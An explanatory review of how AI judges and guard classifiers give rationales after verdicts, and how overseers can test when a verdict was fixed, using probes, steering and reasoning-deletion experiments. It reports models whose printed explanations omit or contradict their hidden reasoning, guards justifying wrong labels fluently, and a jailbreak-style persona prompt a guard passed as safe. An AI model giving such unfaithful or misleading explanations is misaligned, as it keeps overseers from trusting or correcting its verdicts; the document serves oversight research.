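# What explanations given after a verdict can tell overseers

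## Systems that judge first and explain afterwards

A verdict is a label, a score, or a preference between two options, and a rationale is a set of reasons given for it in words. A rationale that a person or an AI system produces only after the verdict is final is a post-commitment explanation. AI developers use automated judges to screen requests to chatbots and to grade the answers of other models. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, then has to decide whether to accept, check or overturn each verdict. The rationale is often the only account of the verdict that the overseer receives.

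*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a guard classifier built at Alibaba to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. In one worked case, a shopping platform has added a category of prohibited goods to the model's instructions. A user then asks for three selling points for a mousetrap, emphasizing its ability to catch weasels. Most people would call the request harmless. The model returned the prohibited-goods label with a confidence of 0.67, followed by four fluent sentences of justification. The stated reasons were that selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife protection laws and that promoting them online might bypass local licensing.

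Lin and colleagues present the case as a success, because the platform's list of prohibited goods includes "wildlife and hunting tools". But the rationale cites laws and licences that the list does not mention, and it does not cite the listed item. An overseer cannot tell from the rationale whether the listed item, the word "weasels" or something else in the prompt produced the label. The model also generated the label as its first token (a word or fragment of a word), before any of the rationale.

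### Where the reasons come from

Most guard classifiers give no reasons for their verdicts. Of the 18 that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *TRACE*, only four, from three model families, generated explanations. Guards that do generate explanations learned the wording in training. For YuFeng-XGuard, larger language models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote a label and a rationale for each training example, a stronger model checked them, and the guard learned to produce the label and then the rationale. The rationales it trained on therefore record another model's reasons, not measurements of what happens inside the guard. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, instead trained a small model to classify a prompt while also marking the words in it that explain the classification.

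A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. It normally returns only a number. Language models can also do this scoring, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt template that requires a whole number from 0 to 9 and forbids any explanation. An overseer who wants reasons for such a score has to request them separately, after the score is given.

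An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade or compare texts. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, distinguish three possible outputs: a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the text. The prompt or training determines their order, and putting the result first often saves time and computation. The model in *JudgeLM* (2023) gives its scores before its reasons, so a user can leave the reasons out. Doing so cut the time to judge 5,000 pairs of answers to 24 minutes, about a seventeenth of the time needed by judges that wrote out their reasons. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), asking for the score first reduced each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

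Many annotation forms also ask human reviewers to support the labels they give to text. The people who checked 1,000 cases for Wu and colleagues marked each text safe or unsafe and copied out the passages that supported their choice. Sometimes reviewers explain a verdict they did not choose. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave more than 6,000 crowd workers pairs of sentences with the correct labels and asked them to write why each label was right. People remember their reasons or reconstruct them, and they can give confident reasons for choices they never made.

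### Two orders of generation

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the input and everything written so far. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Write x for the input, v for the verdict and r for the rationale. A model that gives its verdict first generates the pair with probability

P(v, r | x) = P(v | x) · P(r | x, v)

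and a model that gives its reasons first generates it with probability

P(v, r | x) = P(r | x) · P(v | x, r).

The rules of probability make the two products equal for any one joint distribution, but in practice it matters which factor the model computes first. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore writes each order as two sampling steps, with the second depending on the outcome of the first. Running the same model in both orders generally gives two different joint distributions, so the verdict on a given input can change with the order.

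In the verdict-first product, r does not appear in P(v | x), so the written rationale cannot have caused the verdict. An operator of YuFeng-XGuard gets the same label whether generation stops after the first token or continues. The operator also sets a confidence threshold for blocking. In their tests, Lin and colleagues used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the mousetrap request and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through, but the rationale would be the same because the model generates it from only the input and the label.

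Rationales can still influence verdicts through training. YuFeng-XGuard's training maximises log P(v | x) + log P(r | x, v), and both terms adjust the same parameters. Lin and colleagues argue that this steers the model towards classifications it can coherently justify. The effect can only be indirect, since the second term trains the model to explain the reference label and does not penalise it for choosing a label that is hard to defend. The rationale for a particular prompt still cannot affect the verdict on that prompt, because the model writes it afterwards.

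When a model writes its reasons first, the probability of the verdict is P(v | x, r), which is conditioned on the reasons r, so the reasons can affect the verdict. They may not, because the model may in effect have settled the verdict before it writes anything. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) makes this argument about guards that reason first.

A verdict-first rationale can still be informative, because the factor P(r | x, v) contains the input x as well as the verdict v. The model processes the input again as it writes the rationale, using many more steps of computation than it used for a one-token verdict. A rationale that depends on the verdict alone would be worthless. Some of Camburu and colleagues' crowd workers came close to this by filling in templates such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". A reader who already has the input and the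 label learns nothing from such a sentence. The researchers searched for these templates and had 11% of the explanations rewritten.

A rationale that really draws on the input can reveal an error. One model that Camburu and colleagues trained had to decide whether a sentence implied that people were posing for a picture. It wrongly answered that the sentence left this open, and its explanation did not mention that the people were facing the camera. What the explanation did say was sound, and the omission suggested to the researchers what the classifier had missed. However, the classifier and the text generator were separate parts working from the same internal features, so the omission may have arisen only in the generator.

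### Early work on explaining models

Camburu and colleagues compared models that predict before explaining with models that explain before predicting. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Their predict-then-explain model classified each pair, then generated an explanation that began with the predicted label. It labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, against 84.01% for the same classifier without explanations, so adding explanations barely reduced accuracy. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model labelled 80 correctly, and the researchers judged only about 35% of the explanations for those 80 to be correct.

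Their explain-then-predict model wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 50%, or to 64% with an attention mechanism (which lets the generator refer back to individual words of the input). The researchers selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the explain-then-predict models for the quality of their text, so the models differed in more than order. The design was also stricter than that of today's reasons-first judges, which still have access to the input when they give the verdict. Here the last factor was P(v | r), so the input could affect the label only through the written explanation. Ambsdorf (2022) points out in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* that the structure of predict-then-explain models does not guarantee that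 the explanation describes how the model reached its label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary for that problem comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg criticized researchers for conflating the two, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example was a court that relies on a program's prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

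*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example of a plausible but unfaithful rationale. A language model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might be satisfied with it, but neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that had changed.

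Camburu and colleagues recount a case that shows how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. A classifier separated documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, largely by relying on words in the message headers such as "Posting" and "Host". A rationale reading "this document belongs to its class because the header contains the word Posting" would be faithful, but it would convince nobody that the verdict was well founded.

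An explanation's accuracy about the input is separate from both how plausible it sounds and whether it reflects how the system reached its verdict. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses "plausibility" for how an explanation reads, whether or not its claims match the image. An explanation can also describe the input correctly, and even give a valid argument for the right verdict, when the system reached that verdict in another way.

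Overseers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with evidence marked in advance does not settle the question either. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, even the best guard's explanations scored below 15% for word overlap with the passages that the benchmark marks as evidence. The explanations evidently do not quote what the annotators would quote, but they could still identify what determined the guard's verdict. Sun notes that researchers have to rely on indirect measures, which can disagree, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies and that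 a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails.

### Three jobs for a rationale

An overseer may want a rationale to describe what caused a verdict, to show that a verdict is wrong, or to help correct a wrong one. Only the first purpose requires faithfulness by definition, and a rationale can serve one purpose but fail at the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains each output by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust any output that comes with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. The highlights are of limited help in fixing errors. If the only labels are safe and unsafe, a user who knows that a verdict is wrong also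 knows the right one. But a guard like YuFeng-XGuard chooses among 28 categories of risk, and a highlighted comma doesn't show which category is correct or how to prevent the next mistake.

The header-word classifier is the reverse case. A faithful rationale would discredit its method and suggest stripping the headers and retraining. But it would do little to expose individual errors, because 94% of the verdicts are right. An overseer who overturned every verdict that rested on a header word would probably reverse many more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

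Real guards sometimes produce fluent justifications for wrong verdicts. Wu and colleagues gave YuFeng-XGuard a prompt that orders a chatbot to take on a persona free of all ethical rules, and then asks which psychological strategies people might misuse to intimidate others. The benchmark counts the prompt as unsafe and cites those orders as evidence. The guard labelled it safe, with a rationale that acknowledged an attempt to get around safety protocols but stated that the prompt did not explicitly request anything harmful. That acknowledgement could lead a careful overseer to check the label, but a hurried one would find the text reassuring. *RealGuard* (2026) includes a similar failure, in which the explanation supports an incorrect label of "unharmful".

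A verdict is counted as wrong when it disagrees with the reference label, but reference labels are sometimes wrong too. In *GLiGuard* (2026), the benchmark's label was ambiguous or arguably incorrect for a substantial share of a guard's apparent mistakes. A rationale that contradicts the reference label is occasionally right.

To repair a system, an overseer needs something to act on. Wu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard, which flagged a harmless financial question. They concluded from its explanation that the model had confused a general overview of investment products with unqualified financial advice. GPTSafeGuard is a reasoning model, so this is not a clear example of a system that judges first and explains afterwards, and the diagnosis rests on the wording of the explanation. The example is still useful because GPTSafeGuard applies a policy that its operator writes. The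 operator can narrow the rule on financial advice and run the question again. If the model no longer flags the question but still flags real cases of bad advice, the repair has worked, whether or not the explanation described what caused the original verdict.

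## Finding out when the verdict was fixed

A system's commitment point is the moment after which nothing it writes changes its verdict. It can come before the rationale, even when the rationale is printed above the verdict. An overseer can search for it in four steps: read the output format, find out whether hidden reasoning precedes the printed verdict, remove or replace the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes, and train a probe on the model's internal activations. Documentation is often enough for the first two steps. The third requires control over the text that the model continues from, and the fourth requires access to the model's internals.

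### Reading the output format

The overseer first needs to know which part of the output the software treats as the verdict. With YuFeng-XGuard it is the first token, so the commitment point comes before the rationale. With LLM judges it depends on the program. Some programs let the judge write freely and then search its text for a conclusion. Others generate no text and compare the probabilities of the permitted labels at the first position. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) applied both methods to five small open-weight judges choosing the better of two answers.

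Judges that opened with a label usually kept to it. The researchers checked 300 such pairs for each of four judges, and in 0% to 5.5% of cases the judge opened with one letter and then reasoned to the other. In those cases, a program that reads the first token would record the opening letter, but an overseer who read the rationale would find an argument for the opposite verdict.

When three Qwen3 judges compared answers to technical questions, they would not have started with a label on 12% to 49% of pairs. A program that compares label probabilities still gets a verdict in these cases. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote before giving a verdict. Nearly all the reversals came from the judge picking whichever answer came first. The format had forced a verdict before the judge reached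 one, so any rationale requested afterwards would be justifying an effect of the order.

These rates do not carry over from one setup to another. One judge opened with a label on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. An overseer has to check the exact prompt and labels in use.

### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long passage of working before they answer, and many products hide it from the user. A printed verdict followed by a printed rationale may therefore come after thousands of tokens that the overseer has not seen. Writing h for the hidden reasoning, the model generates its output with probability

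P(h, v, r | x) = P(h | x) · P(v | x, h) · P(r | x, h, v)

The printed rationale still cannot have caused the verdict, but the hidden reasoning may have. The rationale could be an accurate summary of the hidden reasoning, and researchers can test this by comparing the two texts.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, made the comparison for 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, and Young examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, words referring to the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the printed answer. This rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The reverse happened in 0.5% of all the cases examined.

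Young detected references to the hint by searching for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern". Hidden reasoning is usually much longer than the printed answer, so it is more likely to contain such a word by chance, and the true gap between the two may be smaller than the measured one. Access to the hidden reasoning would not always have been enough either, because neither text contained a keyword in 11.8% of cases.

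*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined smaller reasoning models for direct contradictions between their hidden reasoning and their printed explanations. In one example, the model wrote in its hidden reasoning that its answer was not among the options, and attributed this to a typo or a miscalculation. Its printed explanation then presented option A as correct, with no sign of doubt. In the two smallest models, the answer reached in the hidden reasoning differed from the printed one in more than 30% of cases. That figure covers only questions on which the model's answer had already changed with the setting or with an added cue, so it overstates how often the two texts disagree in ordinary use.

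Shortening the reasoning made the record less informative. When Yang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to stay within a token budget, the hidden reasoning fell from 78% of the response to 33%, and the model more often failed to mention cues that had affected its answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that, after reinforcement learning, models for images and text more often gave answers that contradicted their reasoning. An overseer who can read the hidden reasoning should therefore check that it leads to the printed verdict before treating it as the source of that verdict.

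### Removing or replacing the reasoning

When reasoning precedes the verdict, the overseer can test whether the verdict depends on it. The simplest test is to delete the reasoning and ask for the verdict again. A stricter test is to replace the reasoning with reasoning that points to the opposite verdict.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran both tests in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The tests used five models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each model answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from given premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt contained four worked examples, an instruction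 to think step by step, and the options "yes" and "no", labelled A and B in random order.

For each of the 20 combinations of model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 combinations, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, where the answer changed in 32% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 52% for the larger Gemma model.

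A low rate shows that the model can reach the same verdict without that text, but not that it had reached the verdict before it began to write. The model processes the question again when it answers after the ellipsis, and it may work out the verdict then. The test also left out wrong answers, which matter most to an overseer.

For the substitution test, GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These edits changed many more answers than deleting the reasoning had. On the anachronism questions, they flipped between 52% and 78% of answers, compared with no more than 14% for deletion.

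Cutting the reasoning off at successive points can show roughly when the verdict settles. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, split each chain of thought into sentences, ended it after sentence i, and forced the model to answer. If pᵢ is the probability of the model's preferred answer at that point, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence:

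i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

In one model, gpt-oss-20b, this largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence tended to jump at a single sentence. On average, the boundary was nearer the middle of the reasoning than the end. A Gemma model reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that point, the models often expressed doubt or announced another check without affecting the answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also reports commitment near the middle, after an average of six changes of preference.

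Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model solved without reasoning, so their midpoint applies only where reasoning helped. Text after the boundary can also still change the answer. When they altered 20% of the numbers in that text, 95% of answers stayed the same, but when they altered half, only 72% did.

### Probes and steering

An experimenter can look for the verdict inside a language model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a token. The experimenter fits the weights on activations from many runs whose verdicts are known, then tests the probe on new runs. If the probe predicts the verdict from activations recorded before any reasoning, information about the verdict was present at that point.

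Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations from 500 training examples separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. The probe scores a new example by how closely its activations point along w. The researchers measured the probe's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" run scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" run. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover the five models.

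| Task | Probe AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by deleting the reasoning | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. It was lowest on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most. The larger Gemma model's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it could reason first. The researchers conclude that on this task the models work out the answer while they write.

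The checks do not always agree, so an overseer's conclusion can depend on which one they run. On the sports questions, the probe predicted the larger Gemma model's answers with an AUC of 0.96, but deleting the reasoning changed 52% of the answers tested. On logical deduction, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all 50 of its answers without the reasoning, although the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The Qwen model may have computed its answers after the point where the probe read its activations.

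Predicting a verdict is different from influencing it, and activation steering tests for influence. While the model writes, the experimenter adds a multiple of w to the activations a at one layer:

a′ = a + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, and a model reduced to guessing on a yes/no question will change about half its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore compared w with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. Adding these vectors changed up to about 50% of answers. Steering along w was more effective for every model and task, with the clearest difference in the two largest models. However, they kept adding w while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from pushing the answer token directly.

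Steered models produced two kinds of faulty justification for their wrong answers. In confabulation, the model generates a false premise that supports the answer. One model generated the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made it plausible that he had shot a free throw. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them. One model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then labeled that statement implausible. An overseer can catch non-entailment by comparing the reasoning with the verdict, but has to check the facts to catch confabulation.

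In a random sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini found both confabulation (a false premise) and non-entailment (a faulty inference) in 108, confabulation alone in 47 and non-entailment alone in 40. It judged the remaining five sound. The models were under steering, so these proportions do not estimate how often unaltered models make either error.

All five models are small by current standards, and none was grading another system's output. The social acceptability questions come closest to a guard classifier's work. Each question had only two possible answers, so the experiments also cannot show whether a model fixes part of its verdict before the rest. A guard that chooses among 28 categories might settle early that a prompt is unsafe and select the category later.

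### Reasoning models and judges

In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.9 for anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering changed hardly more answers than random directions did, even for anachronisms. The researchers suggest that reasoning models settle their answers mostly during the chain of thought.

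Other reasoning models show earlier signs of commitment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two models deciding whether to call an external tool. Before the first token of reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both of the study's benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, but with steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

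Some of this early signal may come from the prompt itself. Whether the model calls a tool depends partly on which tools the prompt lists, and a classifier that read only the prompt could predict many of the decisions. An overseer who trains a probe should compare its accuracy with that of such a classifier before concluding that the model's decision was already fixed.

How early a model settles on an answer also depends on how hard the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the final answer well before another model could by reading the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader improved at about the same pace. If judging works similarly, a judge's reasoning will tend to come after the verdict is fixed in easy cases and will be more likely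 to affect the verdict in hard ones.

A probe's failure to predict the verdict is weak evidence that the model is still undecided. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes reading a single token performed near chance, while probes combining activations from many tokens succeeded. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that at the start and end of the reasoning, probes could identify which answer a hint had suggested, but in the middle they hardly could. Probes applied before any reasoning could still predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, about as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

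Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied judges directly and tracked the verdict through the layers of the network. They copied activations from a run on a different input into 41 judges. This could change the verdict starting at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, but a simple reading of the activations did not reveal the verdict until about 91%. A judge's activations can therefore determine its verdict before a simple reading reveals it.

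Their results also show why an overseer should train the probe on the judge's own verdicts. On a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer was the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, but probes trained on the human labels matched them 84.6% of the time. Those probes had found information that the judges' verdicts did not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that activations contain some information, that changing them changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They say they have established only the first two. A failure to steer the verdict is also inconclusive, because the direction that best predicts an answer may not be the best one for changing it (*ChainSearch*, 2026).

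### An early verdict can still change

A probe can detect an early verdict that later text overturns. On the anachronism questions, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC of 1.000 before any reasoning, and deleting the reasoning changed 6% of the answers tested. Substituting wrong reasoning changed 78%. Cox and colleagues interpret such results to mean that the model forms a provisional answer before it reasons.

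Models sometimes change an early answer without being prompted. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which DeepSeek-R1 initially favoured the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the model's reasoning took the difference between the versions into account, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

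In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, which would leave the car at home. Jo then examined six runs that ended in "drive". In five of them, a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, output "walk" for the point just before the answer. Jo suggests that reasoning overrode a default at the last moment. But because so few runs were examined, and the reading was taken immediately before Qwen3-8B wrote the opposite, the second model may instead have picked up an association between short distances and walking.

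How strongly a model favours an answer at the outset helps to predict whether reasoning will change it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, borrow a term from psychology for the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. They measured a model's initial belief by the probabilities P(vᵢ | x) that it gave to the n possible answers without reasoning. Its strength they measured by normalized entropy:

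H = −(1 / log n) · Σᵢ P(vᵢ | x) · log P(vᵢ | x)

H is near 0 when one answer dominates and 1 when all are equally likely. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B wrote shorter rationales when its initial belief was strong. These rationales stated a conclusion more explicitly, spent less space rejecting the alternatives, and more often supported the initial answer. These are correlations, and easy questions could produce some of the same pattern.

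In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues tested whether models would accept reasons that contradicted their initial answer. They gave each model rationales that another model had written in support of a different option. On the commonsense questions, Mistral-7B adopted the other model's answer 83% of the time when its initial belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but an overseer can apply the same measure to any judge that exposes its label probabilities.

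### What each check can establish

| Check | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the output format | Whether the software takes the verdict before the printed rationale begins | Whether the model settled on a verdict earlier still |
| Look for hidden reasoning | Whether unseen text could have affected the verdict, and whether it matches the printed rationale | Whether the hidden text describes what produced the verdict |
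| Delete the reasoning | Whether the model gives the same verdict without it | When the model reached its verdict in the original run |
| Substitute contrary reasoning | Whether other text can overturn the verdict | Whether the original reasoning influenced it |
| Cut the reasoning off at successive points | Roughly where the verdict stops changing | Whether altering the later text could still change it |
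| Train a probe | Whether activations predict the verdict at a given point | Whether the model uses that information, or whether the verdict is final |
| Steer the activations | Whether a push along one direction changes the verdict | Whether that direction determined the verdict in an unaltered run |

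## Choosing whether reasons or verdict come first

Whoever writes a judge's prompt can change when the judge commits to a verdict by swapping two fields in the output. Putting the verdict first saves tokens and keeps the written reasons from affecting it. If the reasons come first, they can improve or worsen the verdict. But when the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote them, the operator pays for extra text with little benefit.

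### Early evidence that order moves scores

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) asked four OpenAI models from 2023 to rate sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The researchers sorted dialogues written by a language model into 25 sets, each with at least one fault such as repetition or contradiction. They ran each model ten times on every set in each of six output formats.

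For one GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0613, the mean score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model could use its reasons in choosing a score only when it wrote them first. For a later version, gpt-4-1106, the order made almost no difference (7.54 with the reasons first, 7.69 with the score first), but the mean score changed when the prompt included a request for reasons. In one format, requesting reasons after the score raised the mean from 6.74 to 7.69, and in another it lowered the mean from 8.18 to 7.55. The request is part of the input, so it can shift the score before the model writes any reasons.

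The researchers did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the shift in scores does not show which order is more accurate. Every set contained a fault, so the mean of 3.26 may have been too lenient, but listing faults before scoring could also make a model too harsh. The reasons would not have helped an overseer decide, because gpt-4-0613 gave similar reasons in both orders while its scores differed by two points. An operator who uses a fixed threshold has to reset it after changing the order, because a cut-off of 5, for example, falls between the two means.

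### Agreement with people and with stronger models

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* supports putting the verdict first. The researchers used OLMo2-32B-IT as a judge to rate short passages from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Their initial prompt asked for an explanation and then a score, but the judge agreed more closely with human annotators when the prompt asked for the score first. This order also uses 10 tokens per judgment instead of about 150, which saves about 14 million tokens over 100,000 judgments.

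The size of the improvement is unknown because the paper reports agreement only for the score-first version. On 1,200 passages, linear kappa (which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses) was 0.78 for whether a passage contained a given concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following instructions. The annotators were the paper's authors, although they did not know which method had produced each passage. The task was also easy, since judging the fluency of a passage of at most 100 tokens takes little reasoning. The result therefore supports score-first judging more strongly for simple, high-volume work than for difficult comparisons.

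Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the orders more fully. They had two models, the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a stated criterion. The models wrote a critique and then a verdict, a verdict and then a critique, or a verdict alone. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models rather than with people.

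Giving the verdict before the critique was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. It also led judges to give more credit than when they wrote the critique first, both where the reference labels supported it and where they did not. An operator who considers wrongly passing an answer worse than wrongly failing one might therefore prefer the critique first, despite its lower overall accuracy.

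In seven of the eight settings, another model rated the critique as supporting the verdict more often when the verdict came first. This result is unsurprising, since the judge had already given the verdict its critique had to support, and it is not evidence of faithfulness. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most consistent when asked the same question five times.

Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. Training on verdicts from the verdict-first format gave the best or joint-best average score in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge and in four of eight with the stronger one. Most margins were small. Its largest advantage over the critique-first format was on a science test, where it scored 0.346 against 0.302. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the verdict-first format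 scored higher than the critique-first one on three of four tests and lower on the other, at 0.498 against 0.533.

They suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict of a less capable judge. That could explain why the critique-first format did worse, but not why, with the weaker judge, the verdict-then-critique format also matched or beat the verdict-only format in all eight comparisons. A critique could not have affected the verdict in either of these two formats. However, the verdict-only prompt included an instruction to leave the explanation empty, and this wording may have changed the verdicts, as the request for reasons apparently did for gpt-4-1106. Some of the difference may also be chance.

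An operator can also save money by having the judge assess several criteria in one call. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the weaker judge became more likely to mark criteria as met, mostly those in the early and middle parts of the list. Batching also complicates the choice of order. If a judge gives a verdict and then a rationale for each criterion in turn, its reasons for the first criterion can influence its verdict on the second. Asking for all the verdicts before any of the reasons avoids this.

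### Judges with and without explicit reasoning

The critiques in these experiments were short. Reasoning models write much more before answering, and some let the operator turn this off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. The models chose between two answers in each pair from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which answer is better, and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, including its accuracy without reasoning when the prompt contained a rubric (a written list of criteria).

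| Type of comparison | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning off, with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning problems | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and required 1.82 times as much computation. Giving the non-reasoning judge seven worked examples raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and required 8.16 times as much. Nearly all the benefit of reasoning came from difficult chat and reasoning problems. The smallest model scored below 50%, worse than chance, on difficult chat and on safety, with or without reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for its lack of ability.

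In the safety comparisons, which are the closest to a guard classifier's work, a rubric helped more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy. Their rubrics described what a proper refusal contains and included a warning against refusing harmless requests. These judges compared two answers rather than labeling single prompts, but the result suggests that an operator should try writing better criteria before adding reasoning.

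Reasoning also made the judges' verdicts more consistent under manipulation. The researchers tried six manipulations, including swapping the two answers, claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, and lengthening the worse one. The 4-billion-parameter judge's average consistency was about 85% without reasoning and 91% with it. Consistency was lowest when the worse answer was lengthened, at 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it.

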